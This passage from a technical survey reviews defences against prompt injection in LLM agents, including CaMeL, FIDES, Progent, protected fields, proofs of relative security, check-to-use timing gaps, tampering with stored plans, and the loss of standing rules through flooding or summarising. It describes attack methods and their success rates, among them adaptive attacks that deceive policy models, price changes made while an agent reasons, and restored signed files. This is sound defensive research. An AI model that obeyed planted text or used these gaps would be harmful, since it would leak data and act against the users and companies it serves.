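Those figures don't include the work of writing the policies. The CaMeL paper lists this work as a weakness, along with the risk that users who get too many approval requests will start approving everything. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

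CaMeL's developers also showed that data can leak from their system even when no forbidden value reaches a tool. In one method, the attacker makes the program stop with an error only if a secret has a certain value. Anyone who can see whether the next step happened then learns something about the secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes such leaks partly to Python, whose error handling and loose data types make information flow hard to analyse. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

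### FIDES and the arithmetic of labels

A CaMeL program has to anticipate what the assistant will find. FIDES, built at Microsoft, lets the model choose one step at a time and tracks labels as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a trust label $i$, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label $R$, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result gets the label

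$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

where $i_1 \sqcup i_2$ is untrusted if either piece is. The result is therefore only as trustworthy as its worst source, and only people who may read both sources may read it.

For example, the contract might be trusted and readable by the employee, the company's lawyer and Maria. The thread is untrusted and readable by the employee and the supplier. The comparison is then untrusted, and only the employee may read it.

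FIDES treats everything the model writes as derived from everything in its context, since nobody can say for certain which passage influenced the output. It allows a consequential tool call only if everything that could have influenced the call is trusted, and it allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

The second rule stops the comparison from reaching the supplier, as the company wants, but also from reaching Maria, because she wasn't on the thread. The company would surely let her read it, so somebody has to write an exception or give incoming mail a wider set of readers. The rule is easy to compute, but the labels have to reflect decisions that a company may never have written down.

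The first rule causes a bigger practical problem because once an ordinary agent reads one untrusted email, its whole context is untrusted and the rule blocks every later consequential call. FIDES therefore borrows from the dual-model pattern. If a tool result would worsen the context's label, FIDES stores the parts responsible in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. The model can have a quarantined model process a variable, or it can open the variable itself, which gives the context the worse label.

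FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the thread contains a meeting request. An attacker can still influence the answer, but one bit is too small to carry an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. Whether the policy should allow this depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A false "yes" to whether an invoice is due could cost the company a payment, which is worse than losing an afternoon to a meeting nobody requested.

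On AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. The security therefore comes from the checks, and hiding text mainly serves to recover usefulness. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
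| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks. But an ordinary agent without checks completes 84% on average over the four settings, while FIDES completes 50%. A better model recovers some of this loss. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, because o1 was better at working with variables.

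FIDES fails other tasks by design. Many of the bank tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, as with the bill described earlier. Opening the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES refuses to make the payment. In about 43% of the bank and chat tasks, like these, the right action depends on what the agent reads, compared with only 5% of the office tasks.

The security result also depends on how the test was labelled and scored. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses, so the labels matched the test exactly. A real company has to guess which fields an attacker might reach, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues discounted after a manual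 review, bringing the count to zero. The kinds of result they discounted included attacks that altered text without changing what the agent did.

### Noninterference

The classic standard for secrecy in information-flow control is noninterference, which requires that changing a secret must not change anything an observer sees. If $s$ is the secret, $u$ is the attacker's input and $\mathrm{Obs}$ is everything the attacker observes, then

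$$\mathrm{Obs}(s_1, u) = \mathrm{Obs}(s_2, u) \quad \text{for all } s_1, s_2, u.$$

FIDES guarantees a weaker property, explicit secrecy. It prevents the agent from copying a secret into a message that an outsider can read, but an outsider may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Suppose the assistant sends the supplier an acknowledgement only when the confidential price is above €10,000. The message doesn't contain the price, but its arrival reveals that the price is above €10,000.

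Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would essentially forbid an agent from making any publicly visible call after using a tool that might read something secret. For example, an email assistant could never send an email after opening the mailbox.

### Rules derived from the request

An authorizer, a component outside the agent's model that decides which tool calls are allowed, can also work without labels. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted tools and arguments. Ordinary software then checks each tool call against the list and blocks any that don't match. If the employee asks for a summary of the supplier's thread, the list might allow only reading that thread, and the software would then block a call to send an email, whatever the thread contains.

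Some requests don't say enough to make a complete list. If the employee tells the assistant to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the first list can permit only finding that email. After the agent reads it, the policy model proposes a new list, and by now it may have read planted text too. Progent therefore compares the lists using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Write $A(P)$ for the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. The new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

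$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

so the agent can lose permissions automatically but can gain them only with approval. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed it.

Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues ran this test as a worst case, with a simulated user who approved every new permission, so the solver's comparison never prevented anything and the result depended on how well the policy model judged each update. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies. With the first list alone and no updates, the rate was 2.5%, which suggests that most of AgentDojo's attacks call for tools that the user's request plainly doesn't need.

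Progent has a language model write the policies instead of the company, but the company still has to trust the result. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hand-written rules are prone to error and that planted text may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The model that writes the policies also needs the user's genuine request, which it may no longer have after compaction.

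Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions of the task. If the user asks the agent to book a hotel and a planted review makes it prefer the attacker's hotel, the booking is a permitted call. Paying a false amount on a bill is also permitted if the rule had to leave the amount open.

### Protected fields

Labels and rules often block useful work because a tool call mixes harmless details with dangerous ones. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) separates these details field by field. Text that an attacker could have written may inform an action, but it can't authorise the fields that determine what the action does, such as the tool, the recipient or the approval status.

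Write $W$ for writable text, $X$ for a protected field and $D$ for a typed release, a value that trusted code has checked for one particular field. The rule is

$$W \not\to X \quad\text{unless}\quad W \to D \to X.$$

Suppose the supplier's thread proposes a meeting on Thursday at 3 pm and says the company's lawyers have approved the new terms. Trusted code can check that the time is valid and release it for the calendar's time field, but it can't release the same text as a recipient. The sentence about the lawyers may appear as a quotation in a note to the employee, but it can't set a field that records approval. To set that field, the code would need a reference it can look up in the company's own approval records. Those records provide evidence from outside the message, which was also needed in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example of a forged refund approval.

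Checking fields isn't enough when a field contains something the receiving program will run. For example, a coding agent that fixes a bug has to base its change on the bug report, which a stranger may have written. The system therefore works out exactly what the change would do to the stored code, and trusted code approves that effect. The system also checks separately whether the action may happen, because planted text might leave every field correct but cause the agent to place the same order twice. Each permission refers to the same fixed record of the action, so it can't be used for a different action.

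Santos-Grueiro's design also keeps writable text away from the model while it fills in a protected field. With an open model, the software generates each protected field from a separate prompt that contains only trusted data and values released for that field. With a commercial model, the software controls what it sends but can't verify what happens inside the provider's system.

In 400 test episodes with coding agents, no action ran without the required permissions, and the agents completed 58% of the tasks safely. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 failed because the software couldn't interpret the model's output, 61 because the action never received approval for its effect, and 35 because the approved action didn't complete the task. No unauthorised action ran in 720 AgentDojo episodes either. The agents safely completed 199 of those tasks, but that total combines six test conditions, so it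 doesn't show how much the design reduces usefulness.

An action counts as unauthorised only if it breaks the policy that the software enforces, so the absence of unauthorised actions shows that the software works as intended, not that the policies are right. The checks were still needed, because models proposed unauthorised values in 196 of 300 cases in one adversarial test. Explaining the policy in the prompt reduced this to 67, which is far too many to rely on the model alone.

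Santos-Grueiro also measured how much work it takes to write the policies, which most papers in this area only mention. The policies for 24 kinds of action covered 149 fields and needed 141 tests of the checking code. A first audit found 18 problems, half of them severe, including fields where ordinary text could count as approval. Santos-Grueiro fixed them, but a company writing its own policies would probably make similar mistakes.

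### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

With these designs, somebody still has to decide which disclosures are proper. Noninterference forbids all of them, which is too strict for a useful agent. Suppose the employee wants the assistant to send the employee's free times to anyone who asks for a meeting. The text an outsider receives then depends on a private calendar, which violates noninterference even though the employee asked for it. The usual remedy is a release policy that lists what the agent may disclose, but somebody has to write one for every task.

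*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) proposes comparing an agent $O$ with a hypothetical reference agent $V$. Both have the same plan and the same monitor, the software that allows or blocks each tool call. They differ only in that the model in $V$ never obeys untrusted text. $O$ is relatively secure if it leaks only what $V$ would also leak.

To make this exact, let a run be one complete execution of an agent. $\mathrm{Sec}$ is the list of secrets it reads, $\mathrm{Act}$ is what the attacker sends, and $\mathrm{Obs}$ is what the attacker sees. Two runs $t_1$ and $t_2$ leak the difference between secrets $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ if

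$$\mathrm{Sec}(t_1) = \sigma_1,\quad \mathrm{Sec}(t_2) = \sigma_2,\quad \mathrm{Act}(t_1) = \mathrm{Act}(t_2),\quad \mathrm{Obs}(t_1) \ne \mathrm{Obs}(t_2).$$

In other words, the attacker does the same thing twice and can tell the secrets apart from the results. Relative security requires that

$$\forall\, t_1, t_2 \in \mathrm{Runs}_O:\ \mathrm{leak}(t_1, t_2, \sigma_1, \sigma_2) \Rightarrow \exists\, v_1, v_2 \in \mathrm{Runs}_V:\ \mathrm{leak}(v_1, v_2, \sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

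for all $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, where each reference run starts with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches. The attacker may send something different to the reference agent, and this matters for the calendar. If planted text makes the assistant send the free times, the definition allows it, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same information. If planted text makes the assistant add a password reset code, the definition counts that as a leak, since no email could get the code from the reference agent.

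The definition can be too permissive. Suppose an assistant tells anyone whether their guess at a secret code is right, and planted text makes it reveal the whole code. Each honest answer reveals only whether one guess was right, but the definition allows the leak because the attacker could have told any two codes apart by guessing one of them. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules out this case by requiring the reference agent's input to depend only on what the attacker actually sent, not on the secret.

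Dongol's main positive result is the fence theorem. A fence permanently removes every tool that planted text could make the agent call, when the agent first reads untrusted content. Under the theorem, any plan with such a fence is relatively secure, however the model interprets what it reads. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction causes a single call, that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

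With a fence, the email assistant could no longer send email once it opened the supplier's thread. It could still summarize the thread, but it couldn't reply. The definition of security doesn't include this loss because the reference agent loses the tool too, and even a monitor that blocks everything counts as perfectly secure.

Dongol and an AI coding tool, Claude Code, wrote the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proofs are about 31,600 lines long and cover the theory and the verdicts on 25 small example agents. Several of the verdicts concern defences that appeared earlier. Isabelle confirmed that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but no proof checker can establish whether the definitions describe a real agent.

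| Defence in the example | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Leaks | The worst possible model ignores the marks |
| Removing the send tool before the first untrusted read | Secure | Planted text arrives too late to use the tool |
| Removing it after reading the email and a secret | Leaks | Planted text can act in the interval |
| User approves the next use of the send tool | Leaks | Planted text can use the approval first |
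| User approves the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker sees timing | Only the approved text can go out |
| Two models, no labels | Leaks | The quarantined model can copy private notes into its answer |
| Two models with CaMeL-style labels | Secure, if blocked requests stay hidden | The monitor also blocks the honest reply |
| The same, with a plan that chooses between two public messages | Leaks | The choice of message reveals a private fact |

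The last row shows the weakness that explicit secrecy permits. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent it, but Dongol didn't model that mode. The two rows on approval are probably the most useful for developers, because if an assistant asks permission to send an email without committing to the exact text, planted instructions can still influence what it sends.

The theory covers only leaks, so it does not address an injection that deletes the contract without revealing anything. It also requires a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted. CaMeL works this way, but the ordinary agent loop does not, because the model chooses each call after reading the last result. The proofs therefore give no assurance about most agents now in use, though developers could adopt the design the proofs describe.

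### Adaptive attacks on system designs

The published security figures for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent come mainly from fixed collections of attacks. Earlier defences also looked strong on fixed tests, until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to those defences. Two studies from June 2026 tested Progent in a similar way.

Narisetty and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which both ran the agent and wrote the policies. Their adaptive attack targeted the policy model by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. If the attack worked, the policy model would add the action to the list of permitted calls.

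| Condition | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording meant to fool the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They used only one hand-written attack and eight user tasks in each of three settings. In one of those settings, no attack worked even without Progent. (They work for LaunchSafe, a company building security tools on the same principle.)

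The defended agent lost much more usefulness than Shi and colleagues found, and it made about 15 times as many model calls per task. A policy model as small as Qwen2.5-7B may write poor rules, in which case a company can't save money by having a cheap model write them.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for attacks. A language model analyses why some attempts in a ranked list worked better than others, then writes a new one. The software tries it on the defended agent and adds the result to the list. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in use and sees only how often an attack succeeds. These conditions are more realistic than those in Nasr and colleagues' study, which favoured the attacker more.

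Ma and colleagues tested ten defences. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five stopped almost all of the fixed attacks. An automated search then found attacks that worked against four of the five, all except Progent. Against PIGuard, a detector, the attack success rate rose from zero to 28%. Withstanding the search is better evidence for Progent than withstanding a single hand-written attack, but an attacker who knew Progent's rules might still do better than the search did.

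They also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user leaves the choice of action to the content, as in a request to do whatever an email says. These designs also have the most trouble carrying out such requests, because Progent has to expand its permissions and FIDES has to block consequential calls after opening the email. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area. The usual answer is to ask the user, who then has to judge a request that an attacker may have shaped.

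Neither study settles what happens when an attacker uses only calls that the authorizer already permits. Narisetty and colleagues name this as the next experiment. Such an attack on the email assistant could be as simple as putting a false price in the list of differences that the employee asked it to send to Maria.

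## Content changed between reading and acting, 2025 to 2026

The attacks so far used text that was false or malicious when the agent read it, but an agent can also do harm by acting on text that was true when it read it and has since changed. Suppose the employee asks the email assistant to send the draft contract to everyone on the company's list of approved reviewers. The assistant reads the list, which includes an outside consultant, and begins to write the message. Before it finishes, a manager takes the consultant off the list. The assistant still sends the consultant the contract, because its decision state holds the old list.

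The agent assumed that what it had read was still true when it acted. An attacker who can choose when the content changes can use that assumption to control what the agent's action does. There is no planted instruction for a detector to find, and a label recording that the address came from a trusted source would still be correct.

### From files to web pages

As Jiang, Liu and colleagues explain in *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), operating systems have long had this problem with files. A program with high privileges checks that a user may write to the file at a path, then opens that path. Because a path is only a name, an attacker can replace the file between these two steps with a link to another file, such as the system's password file, and the program will open that instead. Engineers call the interval between checking something and acting on it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

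There are two main remedies for changes between check and use. A program can open the file first and check it through the resulting handle, which keeps referring to the same file whatever happens to the name. Alternatively, the operating system can combine the check and the use in one atomic operation, which nothing can interrupt.

In an ordinary program, the gap between reading and acting usually lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so an attacker has to be quick or lucky. An agent's gap includes the time the model spends reasoning. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.5 seconds between the screenshot and the resulting click (range 3.2 to 13.2). A web page can change in a few hundredths of a second. Asking the user to confirm an action helps against data theft but lengthens the gap, because the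 user may take an hour to answer.

### Gaps between tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study the gap between reading and acting in language model agents. They looked at pairs of tool calls in which the agent reads something with one call and relies on it in a later one. Of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, 66 needed more than one call, and Lilienthal and Hong judged by hand that 56 of these contained a possible gap.

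They then tried three countermeasures, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Prompt rewriting: a model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State monitoring: GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and software stops the agent when such a pair comes up. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
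- Tool fusing: software joins a risky pair into a single tool. In the chat workspace this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

All three together reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%.

The gain was small partly because AgentDojo's requests are explicit, so rewording them seldom changes which tools the agent needs. The monitor also assessed pairs of tools from their descriptions alone, whereas Lilienthal and Hong had considered the request and the plan as well. Fusing two tools shortens the gap between them but does not close it, and it suits only pairs that need no decision from the model in between. If the model must determine which reviewers work outside the company, it needs the list before a tool can send the email.

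The starting figure of 12% is also puzzling, since 55 vulnerable plans out of 66 is 83%. It does match what the monitor would have caught, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, and eight is 12% of 66. Lilienthal and Hong do not state whether they used the monitor to count. If they did, the count left out most of the vulnerable tasks, and the fall to 8% means about three fewer flagged tasks. Either way, the percentages describe how many runs an attacker might exploit, not how often attacks succeed.

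### Gaps within a single action

Jiang and colleagues studied the shorter interval between an agent looking at a web page and clicking on it. Their attacker controls a website that the agent visits and changes the page while the model is reasoning. An external attacker could easily control such a site. The page works normally for people and contains no planted instructions.

Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent checks it and $s_u$ its state when the agent acts. $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. A vulnerability occurs when

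$$s_c \neq s_u \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u),$$

so that the same action applies to a different target from the one the agent chose.

In one of their tests, the user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500, so the agent decides to click the purchase button. While the model is still reasoning, the price rises to $700. The button looks the same and is in the same place, but clicking it now buys a ticket for $100 more than the user allowed. The next page doesn't show the new price, so the agent can't notice the change there either.

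Jiang and colleagues tested 10 open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites, including eBay, Amazon and Google Sheets.

| What changes | Example | Built cases | Real cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 3 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Values | The ticket price rises | 4 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password lapses before the agent submits it | 2 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

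The seven agents that failed on layout did so because they click at screen coordinates and hit whatever has moved there. The other three act on page elements, which they identify by a reference in the page's code. If the intended link is still on the page, the click reaches it, and if the link has gone, the click usually fails harmlessly. An element reference therefore works much like a file handle, but it doesn't protect against the price rise, because the agent clicks the button it meant to click and only the price has changed.

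An expired password fits the formal condition less well, because the agent submits the same password it read and the server rejects it. The harm is also different, since an agent that reasons for longer than each password lasts may keep retrying forever, which is a failure of availability.

Some of the real cases are weak evidence of danger. In two, the agent had to report a share price and the price of Bitcoin, which change every few seconds, and an outdated figure counted as a failure. Almost any slow reader would fail that test. The purpose-built pages are more informative about attacks, though Jiang and colleagues timed the changes to exploit the agents' delay.

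### Checking the page again

Jiang and colleagues' defence, pre-execution validation, works as follows:

1. When the agent looks at the page, software starts recording changes to its elements, text and layout, using features built into browsers.
2. The recording continues while the model reasons.
3. Just before the click, the software inspects the record. If it is empty, the click goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels the click and alerts the user.

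OpenAI's sample computer-use agent had failed all 14 cases, and a warning in the system prompt to watch for page changes had made no difference. With this check added, the agent did not fail in any of 10 runs of each case. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds the model typically spends reasoning.

The defence can't close the gap completely, because browsers have no operation that checks a page and clicks on it in one step. About 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click. To estimate the risk, suppose that the reasoning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between $a$ and $b$ seconds and that the remaining gap lasts $w$ seconds. An attacker who changes the page once, at the best possible moment, hits the gap with probability

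$$\frac{w}{b-a} = \frac{0.13}{15-10} = 2.6\%.$$

In 1,000 real trials, the attack worked twice when the page changed after 13 seconds and three times when it changed at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds. This is about a tenth of the predicted rate, probably because real reasoning times and gaps are less regular than in the model. A change that comes too early triggers the check, so an attacker can't keep trying on the same click. The attack could still work on a few agents if thousands visit the website.

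Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, will also stop the agent, but they did not measure how often. The page was meant to change in every test, so software that cancelled every click would also have achieved the perfect result. On a shop's front page with a rotating banner, the agent might never click anything. An attacker could also cause this by making the page change constantly.

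The check also has to cover the layer where the change happens. Xu considered a stronger attacker, a program already running on the user's desktop, and defended against it by comparing screenshots and the list of open windows just before each click. This stopped all 180 attacks that put another window in the way, but almost none in which an invisible element covered the web page. A monitor inside the page is more likely to detect an invisible element, but it can't detect another program's window on top of the browser.

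### Which changes should stop an action

If the ticket price on a page rises from $500 to $550 but stays within the user's limit, the agent should still buy the ticket. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) gives a similar example. An agent has decided to refund £80 and may refund up to £100. While it waits for approval, the customer might change their display name, or the limit might fall to £90 or £50. Only the fall to £50 should stop the refund. The paper proposes that the software should recheck the conditions affected by a change instead of automatically cancelling the action.

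In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces false alarms. For each of 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting somebody a role, they paired changes that made the operation unsafe with changes that did not, then compared three checks.

| What the database checks as it writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe writes |
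|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
| Whether this record has changed | 80% | 0% |
| Whether the action's conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

With no check, 45.5% of all writes in the test were unsafe. The rate was the same when the software checked and wrote in separate steps and the change fell between them. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of all attempts with the separate check ended in an unsafe write, close to the rate Jiang and colleagues found for their remaining gap. The 80% figure depends on how many of the harmless changes Zheng and colleagues chose to make to the record itself, so it doesn't predict the false alarm rate in a real company.

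Checking the conditions only works if somebody has listed all of them. Zheng and colleagues introduced five hazards that were not on the list, such as a quota running out, and the condition check allowed the unsafe action every time. The cruder check for any change to the record stopped three of them. The other two involved changes elsewhere in the database, which none of the checks detected. Developers who aren't sure they have listed every condition may therefore prefer the cruder check and accept some false alarms, at least for actions that are hard to undo.

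The harness also has to track which version of a record the agent read. When the check relied on the version number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of writes were unsafe, because the smaller models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. When the harness used the number it had stored itself, it accepted no unsafe writes.

Models also need a useful explanation when a check stops them. If the software's response reported only that the version had changed, and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time. If it identified the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried it 1.6% of the time.

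This is easier in a database, which can test a condition and write the result atomically. An assistant can't take back an email once it has sent it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back such external effects until they pass a final check against the user's current request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy. In the reviewers' list example, that check would have to read the list again. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click with a condition attached and carry it out only if the condition holds. This wouldn't stop a dishonest shop from displaying one price and charging another.

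### Altering the agent's own record

The agent also relies on the conversation history, its plan and any memories, which the harness stores between steps. Anyone who can edit that store can change what the agent treats as already decided.

In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested two web-browsing agents against an attacker who could add text to the stored history or plan, but could not change the user's request, the web pages, the system prompt or the agent's code. They point out that companies such as OpenAI keep chat histories on their own servers, while many agents keep theirs on the user's device or with another company. An attacker might reach these through unencrypted files, a malicious browser extension or an exposed database. Changing the store directly takes more access than publishing a web page, although an indirect injection in an earlier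 session can sometimes add text to it too.

Agent-E has a planner that divides the user's request into steps and a second component that carries them out. After each step, the planner compares progress with the stored plan, which gives it a chance to reject a step that doesn't fit. The other agent, Browser-use, has no separate plan and chooses each step from its history. Both ran on GPT-4o.

Patlan and colleagues added three kinds of steps to Agent-E's plan: steps unrelated to the user's task, steps on the same subject, and chains of steps that led from the task to the attacker's goal. If the user wanted a recipe, a chain might continue with a search for restaurants serving the dish, which gives the agent a reason to look up the user's address and then send it to an outside site. When the goal was to steal private data, the unrelated steps never worked, the steps on the same subject worked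 35.6% of the time, and the chains worked 53.3% of the time.

Success also depended on what the user asked. Added steps on the same subject changed the agent's answers on 94.7% of opinion questions but only 18.7% of factual questions, perhaps because the agent could find evidence against a false claim.

In a larger test of data theft on 45 web tasks, Patlan and colleagues added a security warning to the system prompt and put markers around fetched content. These defences greatly reduced ordinary prompt injection, but chained additions to the stored record still worked 46% of the time on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use. This is probably because the markers labelled web pages as untrusted, while the model received the altered plan as the agent's own work. Newer models may do better, but a model has no direct way to tell a step it planned from one that someone else added.

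### What an integrity tag can detect

Software can detect such edits without interpreting the text. When it stores a passage, it computes a tag from the exact characters and a secret key. Before using the passage, it computes the tag again and compares the two tags. Anyone who changes the passage without knowing the key can't produce a matching tag.

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security framework for agents that includes a version of this called authenticated prompts. The harness adds a hash, a short fingerprint of the text and its origin, to the marker around each user message and tool result. If the text no longer matches its hash, the harness can reject it and keep a full log for investigators. Ordinary software has to make this comparison, since the hash is only more tokens to the model. In the published examples, the agent's own messages carry no hash, so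 the design would need extending to catch Patlan and colleagues' edits to a plan. Neelou and colleagues give no measurements.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, cover the whole history by linking its entries in a chain:

$$H_{n+1} = \mathrm{SHA256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma \,\|\, r)$$

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and the bars mean joining the parts end to end. $H_n$ is the fingerprint of the history so far, $\sigma$ is the signature on the request that authorised the next step, and $r$ is the result of that step. Adding, deleting or altering an entry changes every later fingerprint. Each signed request also includes a sequence number, so an attacker can't resubmit an old request.

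An integrity tag protects a file from deliberate changes only if the attacker cannot get the key used to make the tag. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool whose default key is stored on the same machine as the files it protects. Its tags catch accidental damage, but a malicious program running under the same user account can read the key and forge a tag. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that only two of the approaches it surveyed kept records that would reveal tampering.

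A valid tag means the text hasn't changed since the software tagged it, so it doesn't protect against text that was malicious from the start. In one A2AS example, a tool returns a week's emails, one of which contains a planted instruction, and the harness gives the whole result a valid hash. The model then has to recognise the instruction and ignore it, with help from a warning elsewhere in the prompt. The tag on a page listing a price of $500 also remains valid after the price rises to $700.

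An attacker can also exploit the gap with text that was once genuine. In *ElephantAgent*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent whose project file named the service allowed to review confidential code. The original file approved an outside company, and a later version withdrew the approval. The attacker stopped the agent, restored the original file and restarted the agent, which then sent the code to the outside company. The attack succeeded in all 10 trials without a defence and in 7 to 10 trials with each of five existing defences. One of the five signs every memory entry, but restoring an old file also restores its signature, which is still valid.

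Jin and colleagues therefore keep a fingerprint of the latest approved state on separate, protected machines and compare it with the agent's files before each cycle of planning and action. The restored file failed the comparison in all 10 trials. Excluding variations in the model's speed, coding tasks took 2% to 7% longer.

The same comparison detects tools whose publishers change the description after the user has approved it. In tests of this attack, the new description told the agent to pass along internal notes. The attack worked in 5 of 10 trials on the unprotected agent and in none with the comparison. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, argues that attacks using altered tool descriptions and altered web pages both work because software checks something once and then trusts it indefinitely. Researchers have mostly studied the two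 separately. Only two of the 39 papers Rashidi reviewed, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues, were in the category for time-of-check to time-of-use gaps.

The fingerprint doesn't stop an ordinary prompt injection. When a web page containing planted text enters the history through a normal tool call, the system records the new state as legitimate. Jin and colleagues could restore the last clean state afterwards in every trial, but someone first has to notice the attack and work out when it began. Each tag also covers only the exact text from which the software computed it, so once the harness replaces a tagged message with a summary, the original tag can't be used to check whether the summary is faithful.

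## Flooding and summarising that remove standing rules, 2025 to 2026

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 78 papers on prompt injection collected by 20 October 2025. Of these, 41 propose defences. All 41 protect integrity and 17 also protect confidentiality, but none protects availability. The other 37 papers describe attacks, and only two of those target availability, both by disrupting a model's step-by-step reasoning. The survey names availability defences as a direction for future research.

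Availability covers the owner's standing rules as well as data. The email assistant's morning rule against emailing outsiders can stop working by the afternoon in any of three ways:

- Truncation: the harness drops the oldest messages to make room, and the rule goes with them.
- Weakened attention: the rule is still in the context window, but the model gives it too little weight among all the other text.
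- Deletion in a summary: a model condenses the older history and leaves the rule out.

Improving a model's use of long text will make it follow neglected rules more often, but will not help when a rule is no longer in the text.

### Rules neglected in long text

Researchers have studied weakened attention the longest. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that models make less use of information in the middle of a long text than of information near its beginning or end. Providers have since replaced those models, but *Context Rot* (Hong and colleagues, 2025) still found that performance falls as the input grows, even when the relevant information is present, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The most relevant newer result for standing rules is Gamage's finding, from April 2026, that agents break prohibitions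 more often as a conversation gets longer but keep following rules that require an action more reliably, as described in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026).

Newer models may cope better with long text, at least in their main task. Salle and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose windows hold about a million tokens, compact their history at various lengths between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed, though they should have been lower with longer histories if long text seriously impaired these models. The test isn't conclusive, because the shorter limits also meant more frequent compaction, which could have cancelled out any benefit of a shorter history. It also measured how well the models did the task, not whether they obeyed rules.

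### Two early flooding tests

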